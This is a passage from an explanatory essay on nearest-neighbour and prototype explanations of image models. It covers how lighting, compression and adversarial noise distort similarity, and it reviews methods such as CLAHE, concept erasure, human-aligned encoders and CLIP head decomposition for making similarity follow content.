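These results also raise doubts about BiLRP, which combines many LRP explanations. The text on an X-ray is often bright with sharp edges, so LRP might highlight it even if it contributed little to the similarity. Clark and colleagues tested explanations of classifiers, not of similarity, so their results don't show that BiLRP has the same fault. Kauffmann and colleagues' logo result also has more support than the displays alone provide, because adding a logo to every picture reduced CLIP's accuracy. If a heat map or importance score suggests that lighting affects similarity, researchers should likewise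 test this by changing the lighting.

### Changing one property at a time

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, ran experiments of this kind on the prototypes of ProtoPNet, a prototype network. ProtoPNet divides an image's features into a grid, and compares each cell with stored vectors that represent patches of training images. Their version had ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. For each prototype, the network finds the closest cell and turns the squared distance d into a similarity:

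similarity = log[(d + 1) / (d + ε)]

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The network then scores each species with a weighted sum of the similarities. The user sees the patch of the new image beside the prototype's training patch, but not why they match.

Nauta and colleagues changed the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture of the new image and measured how far the similarity fell. They warped the image to change shapes and smoothed away fine detail to change texture. They kept the comparison at the same place in the image, so that the network couldn't switch to another patch. An invented case shows how the calculation works for a blue wing:

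| Change | Squared distance | Similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 2.40 | – |
| Hue | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Texture | 0.20 | 1.79 | 0.61 |
| Saturation | 0.15 | 2.04 | 0.36 |
| Contrast | 0.12 | 2.23 | 0.16 |
| Shape | 0.11 | 2.31 | 0.09 |

The wing matched mainly because it was blue, and its shape hardly mattered. A box around the wing couldn't have shown this.

To describe a prototype in general, the researchers averaged these drops over all the training images, weighting each image by its original similarity to the prototype. Suppose the hue change causes a drop of 1.30 in the wing picture, whose original similarity is 2.40, and no drop in a picture without a similar wing, whose original similarity is 0.30. The plain average, 0.65, understates the importance of hue because the second picture has nothing for the prototype to match. The weighted average is (1.30 × 2.40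 + 0 × 0.30) / 2.70 ≈ 1.16.

Some prototypes were misleading. For one that showed red webbed feet, the measurements showed that hue mattered most and shape very little, although a person might expect it to match other webbed feet. Images of other species with high similarity to it also had red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, but hue was not especially important, and it matched birds with black eyes surrounded by light and dark stripes. These matches support the measurements, but they cover only a few prototypes.

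Nauta and colleagues adjusted the strength of each change so that all five moved the features by the same average distance, so the scores can't show which property matters most to the network overall. If the network was very sensitive to hue, the hue change would have been weaker. The scores are more useful for comparing prototypes, for example to find those that depend on hue more than most.

One of their statistical checks is also hard to interpret. They argue that the scores are reliable because they didn't differ significantly between training and test images. But they report extremely small p-values, which would normally indicate a difference.

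Nauta and colleagues deliberately left out overall brightness, which is the method's biggest gap for lighting. They reasoned that people can recognise objects at different light levels and that human vision is more sensitive to contrast. But the method is meant to explain the network, which may respond to brightness even when people ignore it. They note that other changes would be easy to add, so a researcher could include exposure.

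The same test would work for a pair of neighbouring images. In the earlier two-number embedding, the squared distance between a dark photograph of the stadium and a dark photograph of the town hall is 0.36. Brightening only the stadium photograph raises this to 1.17, so their similar brightness helped make them neighbours. Brightening both would leave the distance at 0.36 and would not show whether brightness mattered.

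### Compression and noise in prototype networks

An experiment with compressed photographs shows how a prototype display can hide an important nuisance variable. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained ProtoPNets on the 200 bird species after heavily compressing all the pictures of 100 randomly chosen species. Compression therefore helped to predict the species, although people could barely see it. They tested the networks on pictures with the same pattern of compression and on the originals:

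| Encoder | Same compression as in training | Original test pictures | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.19% | 44.75% | 35.44 points |
| ResNet-34 | 82.14% | 46.12% | 36.02 points |
| VGG-19 | 81.08% | 49.60% | 31.48 points |

Only the pictures of the 100 compressed species differed between the two tests, so the whole drop in accuracy came from them, and the networks had clearly used the compression. If those species made up half of the test pictures, ResNet-18's accuracy on them must have fallen by about 71 percentage points.

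The displays did not show this. For a compressed picture, the network showed part of the bird beside a similar-looking part from a training picture, and the match seemed reasonable. Removing the compression left the bird looking the same but greatly reduced the similarity and changed which prototypes were most similar to the picture. The earlier crossed tests showed that compression can change the nearest neighbours, and here it also changed the classifier's answers.

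When Hoffmann and colleagues randomly compressed half of the training pictures regardless of species, their ResNet-18 network reached 74.70% accuracy with the compression pattern and 76.32% on the original pictures. A network trained only on uncompressed pictures reached 75.75%. Random compression therefore removed the shortcut with little or no loss of accuracy on original pictures, though the similarities still changed somewhat with compression.

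Hoffmann and colleagues also showed that the location of a match can be wrong. By adding noise that people couldn't see, they made a prototype of a bird's head match the bird's stomach, while the network still named the right species. With ResNet-18, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of 200 test pictures. They designed this noise to deceive the network, so the result doesn't show how often such errors occur in ordinary photographs. They mention lighting as another possible problem but didn't test it.

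### What people do with examples

Even an accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people judge the model's answers. Showing examples of several possible answers seems to help. In the PCNN study described earlier, neighbours from several probable species raised people's accuracy in judging bird labels by 10 percentage points, to about 65%. *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, the PCNN paper by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, also reports an improvement on dog breeds, from 63.55% to 69.21%.

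Users can reject the predicted label if a picture of another species looks more like the new bird than the examples from the predicted species do, without knowing which property made the pictures neighbours. Users were still wrong about more than a third of the birds.

Seeing neighbours can also make people worse at judging the picture itself. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022), 149 people said whether pictures were about baseball and predicted a classifier's answers. After a first round without neighbours, one group also saw each picture's four nearest neighbours. This group's labelling accuracy fell from 98.9% to 92.4% in one round and 93.4% in the next, while the other group's stayed at about 98%. The researchers had chosen pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so the loss might be smaller in ordinary use.

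Seeing the neighbours did help people predict the classifier's answers. In the last round, people who saw them predicted 14.3 out of 20 answers correctly, compared with 12.8 for people who didn't. But the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures, so someone who always expected it to be right would have done almost as well. People predicted better when more of the neighbours' labels matched the classifier's answer, so they may have been following the labels without learning which features the classifier used.

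Highlighting the matching parts has shown only a small effect. Kenny and colleagues asked 163 people to rate from 1 to 5 how correct an ImageNet classifier's labels were. Each person saw 24 wrong labels, all shown with a neighbour and half also with boxes around the matching regions. The overall result the researchers emphasise compares ratings of two different sets of pictures, both with boxes, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the boxes.

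A better comparison used the same pictures with and without boxes. The boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04 for four ambiguous pictures in one set. The classifier had labelled one of these, a picture of a pie decorated with lemons, "lemon". The box made this label seem more reasonable by showing that it referred to the lemons. But the researchers identified the ambiguous pictures only after seeing the ratings, and the statistical evidence was weak. The result also doesn't show that people became better at detecting mistakes. The boxes made wrong labels seem more correct, as the examples in *Play MNIST For Me!* did.

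None of the studies by Nguyen, Glasgow, Kenny and their colleagues reports testing whether the examples' lighting affected people's judgements. Researchers could test this directly by showing people wrong labels with examples from the predicted class, photographed either in the same light as the new picture or in different light. If people accepted more wrong labels when the light matched, lighting would be making poor evidence more persuasive. The test should also include correct labels, since mismatched lighting might lead people to reject good matches.

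## Making similarity follow content, and what is lost

Matching light can make a wrong example look convincing. To stop light from influencing which examples appear, engineers can correct the image before encoding it, change the embedding, replace the distance measure, or change how they select which neighbours to display. All of these can improve a search, but whether they also improve an explanation depends on the classifier, and some can hide the classifier's faults.

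### Correcting the image before encoding it

Histogram equalisation reduces differences in brightness by replacing each pixel's value with one based on its rank in the image. For example, a four-pixel image might have values of 50, 100, 150 and 200 by day and 10, 20, 30 and 40 at dusk. The pixels are in the same order both times, so on a scale of 0 to 255 both sets become about 64, 128, 191 and 255. Equalisation can't undo a change that reorders the pixels. Windows, for instance, are often darker than the wall by day and brighter than it at night.

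A refinement called CLAHE equalises small blocks of the image separately, blends the results and limits how far it stretches the contrast. In *No Fear of the Dark*, Jenicek and Chum (2019) applied it to the lightness of photographs but not their colour, then computed embeddings with the older VGG network. They also used 3D reconstructions of landmarks to select 20,000 new training pairs, each consisting of two photographs that showed roughly the same surface at very different brightness.

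Their main test used 1,125 phone photographs of 125 places in Tokyo. Each place appears from three directions, by day, at sunset and at night. The correct matches for a query were the two photographs of the same view at other times. They never shared the query's lighting, whereas about a third of the wrong candidates did, so this resembles the unfavourable half of a crossed test. Jenicek and Chum also tested ordinary landmark search on collections from Oxford and Paris. The mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was:

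| Images | Added day-night pairs | Tokyo, all | Tokyo, night query and day match | Oxford | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | No | 79.4 | 67.3 | 60.9 | 69.3 |
| Unchanged | Yes | 83.5 | 74.8 | 60.0 | 69.8 |
| CLAHE | No | 84.1 | – | 60.8 | 69.8 |
| CLAHE | Yes | 87.0 | 81.3 | 60.2 | 70.0 |

The Tokyo score rose by 7.6 points in total, but part of the gain came from the new training pairs. With the same pairs, CLAHE added 3.5 points. Daylight search got only slightly worse, with the Oxford score falling by 0.7 points. That score also fell when the new pairs were used without CLAHE, so CLAHE probably wasn't the cause. A neural network trained to normalise the images scored 86.5 in Tokyo, no better than CLAHE.

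Discarding more of the image caused a much larger loss in performance. An earlier network that used only edges scored 75.9 in Tokyo but 17.3 in Oxford. Even with CLAHE and the new pairs, a daytime query scored only 72.5 for finding its night match, compared with 96.5 for its sunset match. Some of that gap may be due to detail that the night photographs did not record.

Equalisation also removes brightness differences that are part of the content. A plain black mug and a plain white one, each filling the picture, could look much the same afterwards. Random colour changes during training cause the same kind of loss when they make an encoder insensitive to the colour of a bird's plumage.

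### Learning what stays the same

In *Illumination Normalization by Partially Impossible Encoder-Decoder Cost Function*, Dias Da Cruz, Taetz and colleagues (2020) trained a network to remove the effects of lighting without examples of correctly lit images. They used an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image and a decoder rebuilds it. An autoencoder is normally trained to reproduce its input, but they trained theirs to produce the same scene under different lighting.

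The input contains the objects in the scene but no information about the target's lighting, so the decoder can't predict that lighting and does best by producing a kind of average. Storing the input's lighting doesn't help the prediction, and training therefore favours an embedding without it.

The researchers tested this on computer-generated pictures of the back seats of three cars. Each seat was empty or held an adult, a child seat or an infant seat, which gives 64 possible combinations. There were 250 training scenes and 250 test scenes for each car, all under ten lighting conditions. The system compressed each picture to 16 numbers and copied the label of the nearest training picture. Some versions also used a triplet loss, which pulls pictures with the same label closer together than pictures with different labels. The accuracies were:

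| Target picture | Triplet loss | Cayenne | Kodiaq | Kona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as input | No | 74.1% | 80.1% | 73.3% |
| Other lighting | No | 86.8% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| Same as input | Yes | 90.8% | 91.7% | 89.9% |
| Other lighting | Yes | 92.4% | 93.5% | 93.0% |

Changing the target improved accuracy by 7 to 13 points without the triplet loss but by only 2 to 3 points with it. The labels therefore account for much of the best system's accuracy.

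The method removes whatever changes between the training pictures, which may include content. When Dias Da Cruz and colleagues applied it to outdoor webcam pictures, it removed most of the people and cars along with the shadows. It also needs pictures of identical scenes under different lighting, which are hard to collect. For new scenes, the rebuilt pictures were sometimes blurry. Rebuilding the nearest training picture instead gave a clean result with the right class, but not necessarily the right pose.

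### Rescaling the embedding

Whitening gives every direction in an embedding a variance of 1. In the balanced two-number example, a change of building adds 0.36 to the squared distance and a change of brightness adds 0.81. After whitening, each adds 4, because two equally common values with a variance of 1 are 2 apart. A dark query is then equally far from a bright photograph of the same building and a dark photograph of a different one.

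Whitening helps with brightness, but it can also make a previously harmless trace of another variable important. Suppose a third number is 0 for one camera and 0.1 for another. A change of camera originally adds only 0.01 to the squared distance, but after whitening it adds 4, as much as a change of building.

Jenicek and Chum used whitened embeddings in all their searches, so their results don't show how much whitening helped. Whitening alone wasn't enough, since searches for night matches to daytime queries scored only 62.0 without CLAHE or the new training pairs.

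A discriminant projection, such as the one in Fisherfaces, uses labels to decide which directions matter. One version divides the values along each direction by their standard deviation within a class. Suppose this standard deviation is 0.05 for the building number, because of changes in viewpoint, and 0.45 for brightness. The difference between buildings becomes 0.6 / 0.05 = 12, and the difference between dark and bright becomes 0.9 / 0.45 = 2. The squared distance is now 144 to the wrong building in the same light and 4 to the right building in different light.

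The labelled images must show each class in varied light. If every stadium photograph is dark and every town hall photograph is bright, brightness hardly varies within a class, so the projection magnifies differences in brightness.

### Erasing a lighting direction

A more selective approach removes only the information about lighting. *LEACE* (2023) shows how to erase a labelled property while changing the embeddings as little as possible on average. The method relies on a theorem that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess, as measured by the usual training losses, if and only if the average embedding is the same for every value of the property. Erasing lighting in this sense therefore requires giving dark and bright photographs the same average embedding.

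The calculation has four steps:

1. Label each photograph as dark or bright, and measure how each number in the embedding covaries with the label.
2. Whiten the embeddings.
3. Remove the one direction that covaries with the label.
4. Undo the whitening, so that the other directions keep their original scale.

In a balanced collection, the average embedding is (0.3, 0) for dark photographs and (0.3, 0.9) for bright ones. Only the second number differs, so the method sets it to the overall average of 0.45 in every embedding. A dark stadium at (0, 0) and a bright one at (0, 0.9) both move to (0, 0.45). The squared distance between them falls from 0.81 to 0, while the squared distance between a dark stadium and a dark town hall stays at 0.36, so a search from the dark stadium now ranks the bright stadium ahead of the dark town hall.

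### When lighting and content are correlated

In the earlier collection of mostly dark stadiums and mostly bright town halls, the average embedding is (0.06, 0) for dark photographs and (0.54, 0.9) for bright ones. To make these averages equal, the method must also change the building number, adding 0.24 in dark photographs and subtracting 0.24 in bright ones.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, propose a variant that removes the directions in which lighting changes the embedding within each class. Here are the results of both methods:

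| Photograph | Share of collection | Original | Ordinary erasure | Erasure within classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark stadium | 45% | (0, 0) | (0.24, 0.45) | (0, 0.09) |
| Bright stadium | 5% | (0, 0.9) | (−0.24, 0.45) | (0, 0.09) |
| Dark town hall | 5% | (0.6, 0) | (0.84, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.81) |
| Bright town hall | 45% | (0.6, 0.9) | (0.36, 0.45) | (0.6, 0.81) |

Ordinary erasure shrinks the difference in the building number between a typical stadium and a typical town hall from 0.6 to 0.12. A classifier could still separate them in this simplified example, but in a real embedding, small variations between photographs could easily hide a difference this small. If lighting were perfectly correlated with building type, the difference would disappear.

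Lighting also still affects the search. A dark stadium is 0.12 from a bright town hall but 0.48 from a bright stadium, so erasure has given it a new wrong neighbour. Erasing within classes avoids this by moving all the stadiums to one point and all the town halls to another. But the stadium point has a lower brightness number, so the embedding still predicts lighting as well as the building type does.

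When lighting and class are associated, linear erasure can give different lighting conditions the same average embedding either across the whole collection or within each class. He et al. prove that it can't do both unless the two classes also end up with the same average embedding.

They measured the cost on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The content was pneumothorax, or air around the lung, and the property to erase was a chest tube. About 88% of X-rays with a tube showed pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The following scores are the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance:

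| What the classifier detects | Original | Ordinary erasure | Erasure within classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

Ordinary erasure greatly weakened the linear classifier, but other classifiers could still detect the tube. Erasing within classes recovered most of the loss and left the tube about as detectable. But only about 100 images per training run showed a tube without pneumothorax, so the estimate of the direction to remove was rough for that class.

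The problem is smaller when the labels are less closely related. On 85 pairs of attributes in celebrity photographs, most weakly associated, ordinary erasure reduced the performance of linear classifiers far less. But small neural networks still recovered the erased attributes, with average scores between 0.863 and 0.903 for the four encoders. He and colleagues erased tubes and facial attributes rather than lighting, and tested classifiers rather than nearest neighbours. Their theorem applies to any pair of two-valued labels, including dark and bright, but the loss could be much larger or smaller for lighting.

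*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes a method that erases a property while keeping the embeddings' covariance with the content label. It tended to preserve accuracy better on text tasks where the property and the label were strongly correlated. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that a method of this kind differed from ordinary erasure by at most 0.009 for retrained linear classifiers. A nearest-neighbour search isn't retrained, so it could benefit more.

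### Fitting similarity to human judgements

Another approach adjusts an encoder until its similarity scores match human judgements. DreamSim, an early example from 2023, used synthetic images. A later method, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Muttenthaler and colleagues, fine-tunes encoders such as DINOv2 and SigLIP on human similarity judgements.

In *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) tested these encoders on human similarity choices. People saw nine photographs and picked the two most similar to the central one. The researchers turned each choice into groups of three photographs, and the encoder had to identify the odd one out in each group. They also trained a model that uses the central photograph, or context, to determine which directions in the embedding count towards similarity.

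Suppose an embedding has one number for animals and one for vehicles. A dog is (1, 0), a canoe is (0, 1) and a horse-drawn cart is (0.7, 0.7). The cart's dot-product similarity to both the dog and the canoe is 0.7. If the context is a deer, the model might double the weight of the animal number and halve the weight of the vehicle number. The cart's similarity then becomes 1.4 to the dog and 0.35 to the canoe, so the canoe is the odd one out. In one of the study's examples, people and the context-sensitive model also chose a canoe.

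Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The encoders had the following accuracy:

| Encoder | Original | Adjusted to human judgements | Adjusted, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 57.1% | 68.5% |
| Supervised vision transformer | 38.6% | 57.9% | 67.2% |

Most of the gain in the last column came from using the context. With similar extra training but no context, the adjusted encoders reached only 58.5% to 59.8%. Context could also identify which properties are nuisances. For example, a second photograph of a stadium in different light could show that the user wants the building to match.

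These results don't show whether adjusted encoders are less sensitive to lighting. Born and colleagues excluded groups in which two photographs had the same ImageNet class, so the test didn't measure whether an encoder rates two mugs in different light as more alike than a mug and a bowl in the same light. An encoder could do well on the test by learning to group animals together, without becoming less sensitive to lighting.

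Adjusting an encoder to match human similarity judgements could even strengthen some colour effects. If people group photographs by a shared orange tint, training on their judgements would favour keeping the tint. That would help a designer looking for a matching mood, but not someone identifying a building at sunset. People can't base their judgements on invisible compression traces, so the training wouldn't favour keeping those, though it may not remove them either. Running the CUTE lighting test on the original and adjusted versions of DINOv2 would show whether the adjustment helps with lighting.

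### Comparing selected components

Engineers can compare only part of an encoder's output without retraining it. Each layer of a vision transformer contains several attention heads, which gather information from different patches of the image. In CLIP's vision transformers, the embedding is approximately a sum of contributions from the heads and other parts of the network. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) used this sum to find heads that respond to particular properties.

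CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the researchers could search a list of about 3,500 descriptions for those that best accounted for the variation in each attention head's output. For one head, these were mainly descriptions of shapes, such as "an isosceles triangle". For others, they were colours, textures or locations. The researchers then searched for neighbours by comparing the output of a single head. In one example, the colour head returned black-and-white objects, while a head associated with counting returned pictures of two objects. They showed examples but didn't measure how accurately the neighbours matched each property.

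They did measure the effect of removing heads. The Waterbirds collection pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers often mistake a water bird on land for a land bird. The researchers replaced the output of the location heads with its average and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background:

| CLIP model | All heads | Random heads removed, best of five trials | Location heads removed |
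|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped in all three models, by 6 to 25 points. For ViT-L, the best random removal gave 10 points, so knowing the heads' roles accounts for only part of the improvement.

This approach could help users see why two images match. A system could show separate, labelled rows of neighbours by shape and by colour. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) introduces a similar tool that lets users search with individual heads, using a text description as the query. But the rows wouldn't explain the original ranking. To test whether colour made two images neighbours, a researcher would need to remove the colour head's contribution from every image and check whether the match drops in the ranking.

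Separating lighting from content may also be difficult. The leading descriptions for the colour head mention both sepia toning, which is an effect of processing, and the colour red, which could belong to the object. Removing this head might therefore remove information about the colour of a bird's plumage along with a colour cast. Gandelsman and colleagues also found that some heads have no single clear role.

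### Changing which neighbours users see

A system can leave the embedding alone and group the neighbours by lighting. Take a dark photograph of the stadium as the query, with another view of the stadium in the dark at a squared distance of 0.09. The candidates are:

| Lighting of candidate | Stadium | Town hall |
|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Bright | 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 | 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.17 |

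An ordinary list ranks the dark town hall above the bright stadium. If the display instead compares the buildings separately under each kind of light, the stadium is closer both times. Within each comparison, lighting adds the same amount to both distances, so it can't affect their order. With real encoders, the effect of lighting would cancel only partly, because it often depends on the object.

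The system needs lighting labels, or at least a measurement of brightness, and the collection must contain each of the two buildings in both kinds of light. Some of the displayed pictures will also be less similar to the query. This could lead users to reject more correct labels, as happened when Nguyen and colleagues showed neighbours from several species.

A simpler change is to report how many neighbours share the query's lighting, but a count such as "nine of these ten pictures are dark" means little without a base rate. If 30% of the collection is dark, ten random pictures would include at least nine dark ones about once in 7,000 draws. But if 85% of the stadium pictures are dark, ten random stadium pictures would include at least nine dark ones more than half the time. A useful display would therefore give the base rate for the predicted class as well as for the whole collection.

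The system can also use Kenny and Keane's contribution search, which weights each direction by how much the classifier uses it. If the classifier relies on brightness, the neighbours will mostly share the query's lighting. This makes them less useful for finding the same building, but better evidence of how the classifier works.

### Better search results can hide a faulty classifier

A search for similar buildings should ignore lighting, but an explanation of a classifier that relies on lighting should reveal it. Take the two earlier classifiers, one with the content layer, which ignores brightness, and one with the brightness layer, which relies on it. Suppose an engineer removes brightness from the embeddings used for the search but leaves the classifier unchanged:

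| Classifier | Neighbours before the change | Neighbours after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Content layer | Dark stadiums, which wrongly suggest that darkness matters | Dark and bright stadiums, which fit how it decides |
| Brightness layer | Dark stadiums, which give a true clue | Dark and bright stadiums, which hide its reliance on darkness |

The search has improved in both cases. With the brightness layer, however, the user sees stadiums in every kind of light and may conclude that the classifier recognises the building, even though it will still label the stadium "town hall" at noon. The same problem would arise if the engineer applied CLAHE or a human-adjusted similarity measure only to the search.

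A neighbour vote avoids this mismatch because the same distances determine both the answer and the display. With a separate classifier, the engineer has to change the classifier's input as well. If the brightness layer receives 0.45 as the brightness of every photograph, its score becomes

0.5 × first number + 0.45 − 0.6

This is −0.15 for the stadium and +0.15 for the town hall, so the classifier now labels both buildings correctly in any light. In a real system, the engineer would still need to check that the classifier's scores stay stable when the light changes. Even if they do, neighbours from the corrected system can't explain answers the old classifier already gave.
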